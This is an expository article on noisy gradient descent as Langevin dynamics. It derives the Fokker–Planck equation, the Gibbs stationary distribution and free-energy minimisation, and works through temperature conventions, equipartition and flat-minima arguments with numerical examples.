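# Noisy gradient descent as Langevin dynamics: how temperature controls the free-energy minimum and generalisation bounds

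## What is noisy gradient descent, and what does its temperature measure?

Noisy gradient descent is a method of training a model, usually a neural network, in which each update combines a small step downhill on the training loss with a small random displacement of the weights. The size of the displacement is set by a number called the temperature. The name comes from physics, where the same mathematics describes a particle jostled by molecules in a warm fluid. At zero temperature the method is ordinary gradient descent. At any higher temperature the weights never settle, so we study the probability distribution they eventually follow. That distribution minimises a free energy, which balances low training loss against spreading out over many weight settings, and the temperature determines how much weight the spread gets. The temperature also limits how much worse the model can do on new data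 than on its training data.

### Training loss, population error and the gap

A network's weights are d adjustable numbers that form a vector w. The training loss L(w) measures how wrong the network's outputs are, on average, over n training examples. The population error is the expected error on a fresh example from the same source. Practitioners can only estimate it, using test data kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the population error minus the error on the training set. For example, a classifier that gets 2% of its training images wrong and 7% of new ones has a gap of 0.05.

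In classification, the loss used for training usually differs from the error used to define the generalisation gap. The number of mistakes is flat almost everywhere as a function of the weights, so its gradient is zero there and can't guide training. People therefore train on a smooth function, such as the logistic loss, and count mistakes afterwards. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) treats the two functions separately for this reason.

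Gradient descent lowers L by repeatedly moving the weights against the gradient ∇L, the direction of steepest increase, by an amount proportional to a step size η. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all n examples at every step, so most training uses a minibatch, a small random subset of the data. The minibatch's average gradient equals the full gradient in expectation but fluctuates around it. These fluctuations, called minibatch noise, are present even if no noise is added deliberately. Whether they amount to a temperature of their own is a separate question.

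### The update rule

With full gradients, the noisy update is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η ∇L(wₖ) − (η / βs²) wₖ + √(2η/β) ξₖ

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026) use this form in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*. At each step, ξₖ is a new vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, so each weight receives its own random displacement with standard deviation √(2η/β). β is the inverse temperature, so a large β means little noise.

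The middle term is weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero, and s² is the variance of the Gaussian from which training draws its initial weights. The factor 1/(βs²) weakens the pull as the temperature falls, which keeps it in balance with the noise. If there were no data, L would be zero everywhere. The noise would spread the weights out, the decay would pull them in, and for small steps the two would cancel at a variance of s², whatever the value of β. Weight decay of this strength therefore leaves the initial distribution unchanged, and any movement away from it comes from the data. Maurer and colleagues use s = 5 in most of their experiments, which at β = 10,000 gives a decay coefficient of only 0.000004.

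### Why the noise scales with the square root of the step size

The noise added at each step has variance 2η/β per weight, where η is the step size. If we measure training time as t = kη, where k is the number of steps, then time t contains t/η steps. Because the variances of independent random steps add, the total variance is 2t/β per weight, which doesn't depend on the step size. If the standard deviation of each step's noise were proportional to η instead, the total variance would shrink to zero as the steps became finer, leaving plain gradient descent. If the standard deviation were fixed, the total variance would grow without bound.

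If η = 0.001 and β = 10,000, the injected noise has standard deviation √(0.0000002), or about 0.00045 per weight per step. Whether this is small compared with the downhill movement depends on the number of steps. If the gradient for some weight is 0.01, one step moves that weight downhill by 0.00001, and the noise is about 45 times larger. If the gradient holds steady, after 1,000 steps the downhill movement is 0.01 and the accumulated noise is about 0.014. After 100,000 steps, they are 1 and about 0.14. Chok (2026), in *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers*, makes the general point that over a short time dt the deterministic movement is of order dt and the random movement is of order √dt, so noise dominates the path locally.

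Letting η shrink to zero gives the Langevin equation,

dw = −∇L(w) dt − (1/βs²) w dt + √(2/β) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous random path whose increments over any time dt are independent Gaussians of variance dt. Its solution is the Langevin diffusion. The variance of the noise is 2/β per unit of time for each weight. (The abstract of Harel and colleagues' paper gives the variance as 1/β, but their equation has the factor of 2.) Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, study the equation without a separate decay term. They assume instead that the loss itself rises steeply enough at large weights to stop the diffusion from wandering off.

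In the long run, the diffusion follows the Gibbs distribution, which is the initial Gaussian reweighted by exp(−βL). The temperature, 1/β, is therefore in units of loss. A loss difference of 1/β changes the relative weight of two parameter settings by a factor of e, about 2.7. At β = 10,000, this difference is only 0.0001.

### The diffusion and the algorithms that imitate it

A computer can simulate the continuous diffusion exactly only in special cases, such as a quadratic loss. The update rule above discretises it directly, and the sampling literature calls this the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. Its finite steps introduce a bias, which Chok calculates for a single weight with a quadratic loss. For L = w²/2 without decay, the diffusion settles to a variance of 1/β, while the discretised version settles to (1/β)/(1 − η/2). A step size of 0.1 makes the variance about 5% too large, and at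 a step size of 2 or more the weight never settles.

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) removes this bias. It treats each noisy step as a proposal and either accepts it or leaves the parameters unchanged, with the acceptance probability chosen so that the long-run distribution is exactly right. As *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) notes, this works at any step size, but larger steps lead to more rejections. The test also requires the loss on the whole dataset for every proposal, which large-scale training is designed to avoid.

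Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) keeps the injected noise but replaces the full gradient with a minibatch estimate. Welling and Teh (2011) brought the method into machine learning in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, and argued that the accept-reject test can be dropped because the two sources of noise scale differently with the step size η. The injected noise has variance proportional to η, while the minibatch noise has variance proportional to η² because the update multiplies the gradient by η. As η falls towards zero, the minibatch noise becomes negligible beside the injected noise, and the rejection rate that a test would have produced also goes to zero.

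They checked this on a model with two parameters and 100 data points, using one example per minibatch and 10,000 passes through the data while the step size fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. Minibatch noise dominated early in the run and injected noise dominated later. The resulting samples closely matched the true distribution. With the earlier values of η = 0.001 and β = 10,000, injected noise exceeds minibatch noise for a weight when the standard deviation of its minibatch gradient is below about 0.45.

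A step size that shrinks to zero also makes exploration very slow, so in practice people often hold it constant, as Maurer and colleagues do. The argument from vanishing steps then no longer applies. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) points out that with a fixed step, SGLD settles on a distribution with errors from both the discretisation and the minibatches. In *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, Paulin and Whalley (2026) distinguish the long-run distributions of the diffusion, the unadjusted algorithm and SGLD. The last two can differ even when the minibatch gradient is correct on average.

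### Entropy, KL divergence and the reference distribution

Entropy measures how spread out the probability is over the possible settings of the weights. Suppose a toy model has only four possible settings, A, B, C and D, and training ends at each with some probability p. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the four settings. It is largest when all four are equally likely and zero when one is certain.

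The KL divergence compares p with a second distribution q: KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q). It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. With q uniform over the four settings, the values are:

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Entropy | KL divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.386 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.213 | 0.173 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.386 |

The KL divergence and the entropy in each row add up to ln 4, so when q is uniform, a lower divergence means a higher entropy. This no longer holds when q is uneven. If q gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, certainty about A has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, and certainty about D has a divergence of ln 8, or 2.08, because D is less likely under q. The entropy is zero in both cases. The order of the arguments also matters, since KL(q‖p) is infinite if p gives zero probability to a setting that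 q allows.

In this example q is the reference distribution, or prior, which is a distribution over weights chosen before the data are seen. Real networks have continuous weights, and the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative and changes when the weights are rescaled. The KL divergence to a reference has neither problem. No uniform distribution exists over all of d-dimensional space, so the usual reference is the Gaussian of variance s² from which training starts and which weight decay preserves. Harel and colleagues also treat the case where the weights stay inside a box and start out uniformly distributed over it. A uniform distribution exists there, and no weight decay is necessary.

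### Converting between temperature conventions

Authors use "temperature" for several different quantities, whose values can differ by a factor of n. Below, β multiplies the mean training loss, as it does in the work of Raginsky, Maurer, Harel and their co-authors.

Bayesian statisticians measure temperature relative to the posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule assigns to the weights given the data. If the loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, then exp(−nL) is the likelihood of the whole training set. Multiplying it by the prior and normalising gives the posterior. The posterior therefore corresponds to β = n, which is temperature T = 1, and in general β = n/T. Whether a given β is hot or cold depends on the size of the dataset. For example, β = 10,000 is T = 5 with 50,000 examples and T = 0.2 with 2,000. If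 the loss is not a log-probability, there is no Bayesian posterior to measure T against.

Temperature can be applied to the whole posterior or to the likelihood alone. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, raise the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/T, which also multiplies the variance of a Gaussian prior by T. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the same definition and distinguish it from tempering the likelihood alone. Changing β with the reference distribution held fixed matches tempering the likelihood alone, not the whole posterior, so results from the two conventions are not interchangeable at T ≠ 1.

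Welling and Teh multiply the gradient of the log posterior, which sums over the examples, by a step size of ε/2 and add noise of variance ε. Setting ε = 2η/n recovers the update rule above with β = n. *Extended Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Large-Scale Bayesian Variable Selection* (2020) uses noise of variance ετ instead, so τ is a temperature relative to the posterior.

Papers on very wide networks use τ for something else, and also write λ or σ²/2. There the network's output is typically an average over m hidden units. The gradient for any one unit's weights then shrinks like 1/m, and the usual remedy is to multiply it by m. If the noise variance stays at 2λ per unit of time, the dynamics is the same as the Langevin equation at β = m/λ, on a clock running m times faster. A network of 1,000 units at λ = 0.1 has β = 10,000. (Harel and colleagues use λ for yet another quantity, 1/s².)

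| Convention | How the temperature appears | Value of β |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss (Raginsky and colleagues, Maurer and colleagues, Harel and colleagues) | Noise √(2η/β) | β |
| General samplers (Chok, Paulin and Whalley) | Target exp(−V), step h, noise √(2h) | Inside V = βL + ‖w‖²/(2s²), with h = η/β |
| Original SGLD (Welling and Teh) | Step ε/2 on the summed gradient, noise variance ε | n |
| Whole posterior tempered (Wenzel and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues) | Posterior to the power 1/T | n/T, with prior variance Ts² |
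| Likelihood alone tempered | Likelihood to the power 1/T | n/T, with the prior unchanged |
| Mean-field papers on wide networks | Noise variance per unit of time 2λ, 2τ or σ² | m/λ, m/τ or 2m/σ² |

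## Why does the noisy dynamics minimise a free energy?

If we run noisy gradient descent many times, with new initial weights and new noise each time, the weights at time t have a density p(w, t) that changes smoothly with t. We can use an equation for this density to show that it converges to the Gibbs distribution and that a free energy decreases as it does so.

### From random paths to a smooth density

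It is convenient to combine the loss and the weight decay into one function, U(w) = L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2βs²). Its gradient is ∇L + w/(βs²), so the Langevin equation becomes

dw = −∇U dt + √(2/β) dB.

Take any smooth function φ of the weights that vanishes at large weights. How does its average over the cloud change in a short time dt? The drift moves w by −∇U dt, which changes φ by −∇φ·∇U dt. The noise has mean zero, so its first-order effect on φ averages out. Its second-order effect does not, because the noise has variance 2dt/β per weight. Half this variance times the second derivative of φ, summed over the weights, gives (1/β)∇²φ dt, where ∇² is the sum of the second derivatives. Therefore

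d/dt ∫ φ p dw = ∫ p (−∇φ·∇U + (1/β)∇²φ) dw.

Integration by parts moves the derivatives from φ to p. Since φ was arbitrary, the density must satisfy

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇U) + (1/β)∇²p.

This is the Fokker–Planck equation. Its first term moves probability downhill on U, and its second term spreads probability out, as heat spreads through a metal bar.

### Zero flux gives the Gibbs distribution

We can rewrite the equation as ∂p/∂t = −∇·J, with

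J = −p∇U − (1/β)∇p.

J is the probability flux, the rate and direction in which probability flows past each point. If it is zero everywhere, the density stops changing. Setting J = 0 and dividing by p gives ∇ln p = −β∇U, so ln p is −βU plus a constant. The stationary density is therefore

g(w) = q(w) exp(−βL(w)) / Z, with Z = ∫ q(w) exp(−βL(w)) dw,

where q is the Gaussian of variance s² from which training starts. This g is the Gibbs distribution, q is its reference distribution, and Z is the partition function.

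The reference is the initial Gaussian because the factor 1/β in the weight decay cancels when we multiply U by β. With a fixed decay coefficient c, the reference would be a Gaussian of variance 1/(βc), which narrows as the temperature falls.

Weight decay also keeps Z finite. The loss is never negative, so exp(−βL) lies between 0 and 1, and so does its average over q. Without decay the integral can diverge. For instance, if a network can classify every training example correctly, the logistic loss often tends to zero as the weights grow, so exp(−βL) stays near 1 over a region of infinite volume. In *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998) therefore require U to grow fast enough before they discuss a stationary distribution.

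The zero-flux argument does not rule out paths that run off to infinity in finite time. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, prove separately that this does not happen with the weight decay used here. They also allow each layer its own initial variance, provided that the decay on each weight matches it. The Gibbs distribution stays the same even if the noise differs between directions, as long as the fixed matrix that sets the noise covariance also multiplies the drift.

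The stationary density changes if the noise strength depends on the weights w. Harel and colleagues give the density for weights confined to a box when the noise variance is multiplied by a function of w. If this function is L(w) + α, with α a positive constant, their formula gives a density proportional to (L + α)^−(β+1), so probability falls as a power of the loss at high loss, not exponentially. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* that a drift that is not the gradient of any function can also keep probability circulating in a steady state with nonzero flux. With injected noise and full gradients, the Gibbs form therefore holds because the noise has the same strength everywhere and the drift is a gradient.

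### The free energy and its unique minimum

For any distribution p over the weights, the free energy is

F(p) = E_p[L] + KL(p‖q)/β,

where E_p is the average over p. Writing out the KL divergence to the Gaussian q gives minus the entropy of p, plus the average of ‖w‖²/(2s²), plus a constant. So F(p) is also the average of U minus the temperature times the entropy, up to a constant, which is the form that Jordan and colleagues use. In the KL version the weight-decay penalty is already inside the divergence.

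To find the minimum, take the logarithm of the Gibbs density and solve for the loss:

L = (1/β) ln(q/g) − (1/β) ln Z.

Average this over p and add KL(p‖q)/β, which is (1/β) E_p[ln(p/q)]. The q terms cancel, leaving

F(p) = −(ln Z)/β + KL(p‖g)/β.

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never negative, because the concavity of the logarithm gives −KL(p‖g) = E_p[ln(g/p)] ≤ ln E_p[g/p] ≤ ln 1 = 0, with equality only if p = g. The Gibbs distribution is therefore the only minimiser. The minimum is −(ln Z)/β, and the free energy of any other distribution p exceeds it by exactly KL(p‖g)/β. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of L, so the free energy has only one minimum even when the loss has many local minima.

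Suppose the toy model's four weight settings A, B, C and D have losses 0, 0.0693, 0.1386 and 0.1386, the reference is uniform, and β = 10. The losses are multiples of (ln 2)/10 to keep the probabilities simple. The Gibbs distribution then has probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and Z = 1/2.

| Distribution | Mean loss | KL from reference, divided by β | Free energy | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
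| Uniform | 0.0866 | 0 | 0.0866 | 0.0173 |
| Gibbs | 0.0520 | 0.0173 | 0.0693 | 0 |
| Certainty about A | 0 | 0.1386 | 0.1386 | 0.0693 |

Putting all the probability on A gives zero loss but the highest free energy of the three distributions. At this temperature, the reduction in expected loss is smaller than the temperature times the reduction in entropy.

*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) uses this minimum to connect two ways of looking at the Langevin equation. Statisticians use the equation to draw samples from a known distribution, while in optimisation it is gradient descent with added randomness. Because the distribution being sampled minimises F, the two groups are running the same procedure. (For very wide networks there is a related free energy over the weights of a single neuron.)

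### How fast the free energy falls

So far we know where the minimum is, but not that the dynamics heads towards it. Suppose the cloud of weights moves with some velocity v(w), so that ∂p/∂t = −∇·(pv). Differentiating F and integrating by parts gives

dF/dt = E_p[ v · (∇U + (1/β)∇ln p) ].

In the Fokker–Planck equation the velocity is J/p, which equals −(∇U + (1/β)∇ln p), exactly minus the vector in the brackets. Therefore

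dF/dt = −E_p[‖∇U + (1/β)∇ln p‖²] = −(1/β²) E_p[‖∇ln(p/g)‖²].

The free energy F falls at a rate equal to the mean squared speed of the probability flow, and it stops falling only when p equals the stationary distribution g. This rate is 1/β² times the relative Fisher information of p with respect to g. The KL divergence of p from g falls at 1/β times the same information. *Mixing Time of the Proximal Sampler in Relative Fisher Information* (2025) gives the β = 1 case, where the KL divergence falls at a rate equal to the relative Fisher information, as de Bruijn's identity.

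In physics, E_p[‖v‖²] is the rate at which a particle in a warm fluid dissipates free energy as heat, so people call the equation for dF/dt a dissipation formula.

### Steepest descent in Wasserstein distance

Many processes lower F. Jordan and colleagues proved something stronger about the Langevin diffusion, which is that it lowers F as steeply as possible. "Steepest" has a meaning only once we have a way to measure how far the distribution has moved, and their result uses the Wasserstein distance W. Its square is

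W²(p, p′) = min E[‖X − Y‖²],

where X follows p, Y follows p′, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. If p is a pile of sand and p′ is the shape we want, W is the root-mean-square distance that the grains travel under the best plan. Two point masses 1 apart have W = 1, and two point masses 10 apart have W = 10. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases, so it can't tell them apart.

When a cloud moves with velocity v, its Wasserstein speed is at most √E_p[‖v‖²], with equality when v is the gradient of some function. At a given speed, dF/dt is most negative when v points opposite to ∇U + (1/β)∇ln p. The Fokker–Planck velocity points in this direction and is itself a gradient. *A trajectorial approach to the gradient flow properties of Langevin-Smoluchowski diffusions* (2020) makes the comparison rigorous by perturbing the drift with another gradient field. It finds that along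 the unperturbed diffusion, the rate at which the KL divergence falls per unit of Wasserstein distance equals the square root of the relative Fisher information (again for β = 1).

Jordan and colleagues took a different route. As far as they knew, the Wasserstein distance did not come from a smooth geometry in which one could simply write down a gradient, so they used small finite steps. Ordinary gradient descent on a function U can take this form too: from the current point x, move to the x′ that minimises ‖x′ − x‖²/2 + hU(x′), where h is a small step in time. The minimiser satisfies x′ = x − h∇U(x′), which is a gradient step with the gradient taken at the new point. Their scheme does the same with distributions:

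pₖ₊₁ = the p that minimises ½W²(pₖ, p) + hF(p).

Each step chooses a new distribution that has low free energy without being far from the old one. They showed that each step has exactly one solution, and that the sequence converges to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation as h shrinks to zero. For any h, the free energy can't rise at any step, because staying at pₖ is always an option.

With one weight and L = w²/2, the scheme can be computed by hand. Let β = 100 and s = 1, so that U = 1.01w²/2 and the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.0995. Suppose the cloud starts as a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01. The squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians on a line is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations. One step with h = 0.1 moves the mean to 0.908 and increases the standard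 deviation to 0.035. The loss term moves the mean toward 0, the entropy term widens the cloud, and the distance term limits both changes.

The Wasserstein picture also limits how far training can move the distribution. Blumenthal and colleagues derive a lower bound on the heat that any such process dissipates when it moves a distribution a given distance in a given time. For the Langevin diffusion this becomes

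F(p₀) − F(pₜ) ≥ W²(p₀, pₜ)/t.

If training starts from the reference distribution, F(p₀) is the average initial loss. Since F is never negative, W is at most √(t F(p₀)). With an initial loss of 0.7 and t = 10 (10,000 steps at η = 0.001), the distribution moves a distance of at most about 2.6, however many weights there are. A single run can move much further. At β = 10,000 with a million weights, the noise alone displaces the weight vector by about 45 in that time. Almost all of this movement rearranges points within the distribution without changing its shape.

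### The second law for Markov processes

The fall of F also follows from a much more general result, which needs neither gradients nor Gaussian noise. A Markov process is one whose next state depends on its current state and not on earlier ones, and it is time-invariant if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Cover (1994), in *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?*, gives the following law for such processes with finitely many states. If r is a stationary distribution and pₖ is the distribution after k steps, then

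KL(pₖ₊₁‖r) ≤ KL(pₖ‖r).

The proof compares two versions of a single transition from x to y. In one version x follows pₖ, so y follows pₖ₊₁. In the other x follows r, so y follows r as well. Call the joint distributions of the pair (x, y) P and R. The KL divergence between joint distributions splits into the divergence for one variable plus the average divergence for the other variable given the first. Splitting on x gives

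KL(P‖R) = KL(pₖ‖r) + 0,

because both versions have the same transition probabilities from x to y. Splitting on y gives

KL(P‖R) = KL(pₖ₊₁‖r) + (a term that is never negative),

and comparing the two lines proves the law. The second line is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that discarding information, here the value of x, can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. The same proof works for continuous weights. For continuous time, Harel and colleagues apply it to the process observed at regular intervals.

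Swapping the two distributions in the proof shows that KL(r‖pₖ) never increases either, as Murray and Salakhutdinov (2008) note in *Notes on the KL-divergence between a Markov chain and its equilibrium distribution*. Harel and colleagues prove that the largest log-ratio between the two densities also never increases, and they build a generalisation bound on these results.

The second law of thermodynamics, that entropy never decreases, is a special case. Cover shows that this law holds from every starting distribution only if the stationary distribution is uniform. In the toy model, entropy falls from 1.386 to 1.213 as the process moves from a uniform distribution to the Gibbs distribution, while the KL divergence from the Gibbs distribution falls from 0.173 to 0.

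For the Langevin diffusion, r is the Gibbs distribution g. Since F(p) exceeds its minimum by KL(p‖g)/β, the law again implies that F never rises. But the law gives no rate, and doesn't guarantee that the divergence falls at all. For example, a process that starts in one of two states and alternates between them forever keeps a divergence of ln 2 from its stationary distribution. The process must therefore also be aperiodic to guarantee that the divergence falls to zero, although Cover writes that a unique stationary distribution is enough.

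The law also applies to algorithms used in practice if their step size is constant. The discretised update is then a time-invariant Markov process, and so is SGLD if it draws each minibatch independently. The distribution of the weights therefore never moves further from the algorithm's own stationary distribution, if one exists. But that stationary distribution differs slightly from the Gibbs distribution g, so F can rise. For example, if the weights start exactly in g, F starts at its minimum and can only go up. A step size that shrinks during training, as in Welling and Teh's original method, changes the transition probabilities from step to step, so the law in this form no longer applies.

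### Why the loss can rise while the free energy falls

F is a property of a distribution over weights. A single run has only one weight vector at any moment, and a distribution concentrated on one vector has infinite KL divergence from the Gaussian reference. So the loss curve of a run is not a plot of F, and nothing in the theory prevents it from rising. Even the loss averaged over many runs can rise. Tsipory and colleagues use Itô's formula, the chain rule for random paths, to find how this average changes. With the same initial variance for every weight, it is

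d/dt E[L] = E[ −‖∇L‖² + (1/β)∇²L − (1/βs²) w·∇L ].

The first term is the progress of ordinary gradient descent. The second is the effect of the noise, and it is positive wherever the loss curves upwards on average across directions, as it does near a minimum. The gradient is small there, so the noise term can outweigh the first.

If the cloud in the one-weight example, with β = 100 and s = 1, starts at the bottom of the loss with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, its average loss rises while F falls. The average loss starts at 0.00005, initially rises at about 0.0099 per unit of time, and approaches 0.00495 in the long run. Over the same period, F falls from 0.0411 to 0.0231 because the cloud spreads out, which reduces KL(p‖q)/β from 0.0411 to 0.0181.

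If training starts from the reference distribution q, the average loss can rise and fall but never exceeds its initial value. This is because E[L] ≤ F(pₜ) ≤ F(q) at every later time, and F(q) is the average loss at initialisation. The bound applies only to the average, so the loss in an individual run may still exceed its initial value.

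## How does changing the temperature move the minimum?

With the reference distribution q held fixed, raising β from zero moves the Gibbs distribution that minimises the free energy from q towards the weights with the lowest training loss.

### The two limits

At β = 0 the factor exp(−βL) equals 1 for every weight vector, so the Gibbs distribution is the reference distribution and the data have no influence. As β grows, the factor exp(−βδ) for weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by δ goes to zero for any positive δ, so the distribution concentrates on the lowest-loss weights. The toy model with four settings, whose losses are 0, 0.0693, 0.1386 and 0.1386, shows the progression:

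| β | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Mean loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.0866 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.0520 | 0.173 |
| 20 | 0.727, 0.182, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.0252 | 0.564 |
| 100 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.00007 | 1.379 |

If several settings tie for the lowest loss, they keep the relative probabilities that q gives them, however large β becomes. Large networks usually have a continuum of tied settings, and the limit as β grows then also depends on how steeply the loss rises away from that continuum.

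The logistic loss may have no minimum. With one weight, L = exp(−w) and a reference of standard deviation s = 5, the Gibbs density peaks at w ≈ 10.1 when β = 10,000 and at w ≈ 14.4 when β = 1,000,000. Cooling by a factor of 100 moves the peak outwards by less than 50%, but further cooling keeps moving it outwards without limit.

### The derivatives of ln Z

The partition function, Z = ∫ q exp(−βL) dw, contains β only in the exponent. Differentiating −ln Z therefore brings down a factor of L:

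d(−ln Z)/dβ = (1/Z) ∫ q L exp(−βL) dw = E_g[L],

which is the mean training loss. Differentiating again, and remembering that Z also depends on β, gives

d²(−ln Z)/dβ² = −(E_g[L²] − E_g[L]²) = −Var_g(L).

A variance can't be negative, so the mean training loss never rises as β rises. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) proves that it strictly decreases unless L is constant. In the toy model, the variance at β = 10 is 0.0033, and raising β to 11 lowers the mean loss by about 0.0033.

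The KL divergence from the reference, KL(g‖q), equals −ln Z − βE_g[L], and its derivative is β Var_g(L). Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the loss and moves the distribution away from the reference, and both changes are fastest where the loss varies most. (Maurer and colleagues integrate these derivatives over β to obtain a generalisation bound that can stay informative at low temperature.)

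The guarantee covers only the loss in the exponent. For any other function f of the weights, the same differentiation gives

dE_g[f]/dβ = −Cov_g(f, L),

where Cov is the covariance. If f is the population error, it falls with β as long as weights with lower training loss also tend to have lower population error. Where that relation reverses, further cooling makes the population error worse. The guarantee also needs a fixed reference. If the weight-decay coefficient stays fixed instead, the quantity that can't rise is the mean of the loss plus the decay penalty, and the mean loss alone may go up.

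### A quadratic loss

Near a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, the loss is approximately

L = L₀ + ½ Σ kᵢ wᵢ²,

where L₀ is the loss at the minimum, wᵢ is the displacement along the i-th direction and kᵢ is the curvature there. Suppose that q is broad enough to be nearly constant across this region. The Gibbs density is then proportional to exp(−½β Σ kᵢ wᵢ²), a Gaussian with variance 1/(βkᵢ) in direction i. The mean excess loss from that direction is ½kᵢ × 1/(βkᵢ) = 1/(2β), and the total over d directions is

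E_g[L] − L₀ = d/(2β).

Noise adds the same amount to the average loss in every direction, regardless of the curvature k. Physicists call this the equipartition theorem. At β = 10,000, a direction with k = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and one with k = 100 has a standard deviation of 0.001, but each adds 0.00005 to the loss. With d = 1,000 directions, the total is 0.05. In training, this total is a loss floor, which remains in the long run because the noise never stops.

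The loss also stays close to this value. Its variance is d/(2β²), so in the example the loss has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.002. The density is highest at the minimum, but in 1,000 dimensions almost all the volume lies some distance away, so the weights are practically never at the minimum.

A reference of finite width reduces the contribution of very flat directions. For a minimum at zero, the variance along a direction becomes 1/(βk + 1/s²), and the contribution to the loss becomes

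(1/(2β)) × βks²/(1 + βks²).

With s = 5 and β = 10,000, a direction with curvature 0.000004 contributes half the usual amount, and flatter directions contribute less. The d in d/(2β) is therefore effectively the number of directions with curvature well above 1/(βs²).

### A deep basin against a wide one

Now suppose that the loss has two separate minima. One is deeper by 0.01, and the other is wider, with half the curvature in each of d = 100 directions. If we approximate each basin by a Gaussian, its share of the probability is proportional to

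q(w\*) exp(−βL(w\*)) × Π √(2π/(βkᵢ)),

where w\* is its lowest point and the product runs over the directions. If q is equally high at both minima, the ratio of the deep basin's probability to the wide basin's is

exp(0.01β) / 2⁵⁰.

The factor of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, is the ratio of the wide basin's volume to the deep one's, because halving the curvature widens a basin by √2 in each of 100 directions. The two basins are equally probable when 0.01β = 50 ln 2, or β ≈ 3,470. As β rises past this value, the deep basin replaces the wide one as the more probable.

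The probability shifts abruptly to the deep basin, which has about 1% of it at β = 3,000 and 99.5% at β = 4,000. At the crossing point, the loss is about 0.014 if the weights are in the deep basin and 0.024 if they are in the wide one. Uncertainty about which basin they are in makes the variance of the loss about seven times as large as within either basin, so the mean loss falls unusually fast there as β increases.

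The reference distribution q can also shift the crossing. If s = 5 and the deep minimum's squared distance from the origin is 500 larger than the other minimum's, q is lower at the deep minimum by a factor of e¹⁰, and the crossing moves to β ≈ 4,470. For comparison, a typical draw from q has a squared distance of 2,500.

Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) derived this competition for the Bayesian posterior in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*. With β = n, the ratio of weights to examples acts as a temperature, because volume effects grow with d and loss effects with n. In the two-basin example, the deep basin has the lower free energy once there are more than about 35 examples per weight. Networks often have more weights than examples, and in that regime width matters most.

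### What this implies about flat minima

Many researchers have argued that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. The two-basin calculation shows only that a wide basin can hold nearly all of the probability even when a deeper one exists. It uses no test data, so it can't show that the wide basin has lower population error. It also describes the long-run distribution, which training may not reach because crossing between basins may take far longer than any practical training run.

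Zhang and colleagues found some direct evidence of a correlation between wider minima and lower test error when they trained a network of 1,320 weights 50 times on 500 images of aeroplanes and cars. But about 10% of the curvatures they measured were negative, so they had to discard every curvature smaller than the magnitude of the most negative one. Their measure of width depends on that cutoff.

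A more basic difficulty is that flatness depends on the parameterisation. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function the same. But the curvature falls by a factor of 100 along the incoming weights and rises by a factor of 100 along the outgoing ones. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry to make minima arbitrarily sharp without affecting generalisation. They also proved that the low-loss region around every non-trivial minimum of such a network has infinite volume, so all of these minima are equally flat when measured by plain volume.

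The reference distribution q resolves the tie because it gives each region a finite probability, which doesn't depend on the coordinates if we transform q along with the weights. At the minimum, q/√(det H) stays fixed under reparameterisation, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The determinant alone can change, for example when we stretch a single coordinate. Zhang and colleagues write that their entropy is unaffected by reparameterisation because it uses this determinant, which is therefore not true in general. Any claim that noisy training selects flat minima is relative to a reference distribution, and drawing the initial weights from a different distribution can change which minima count as wide.

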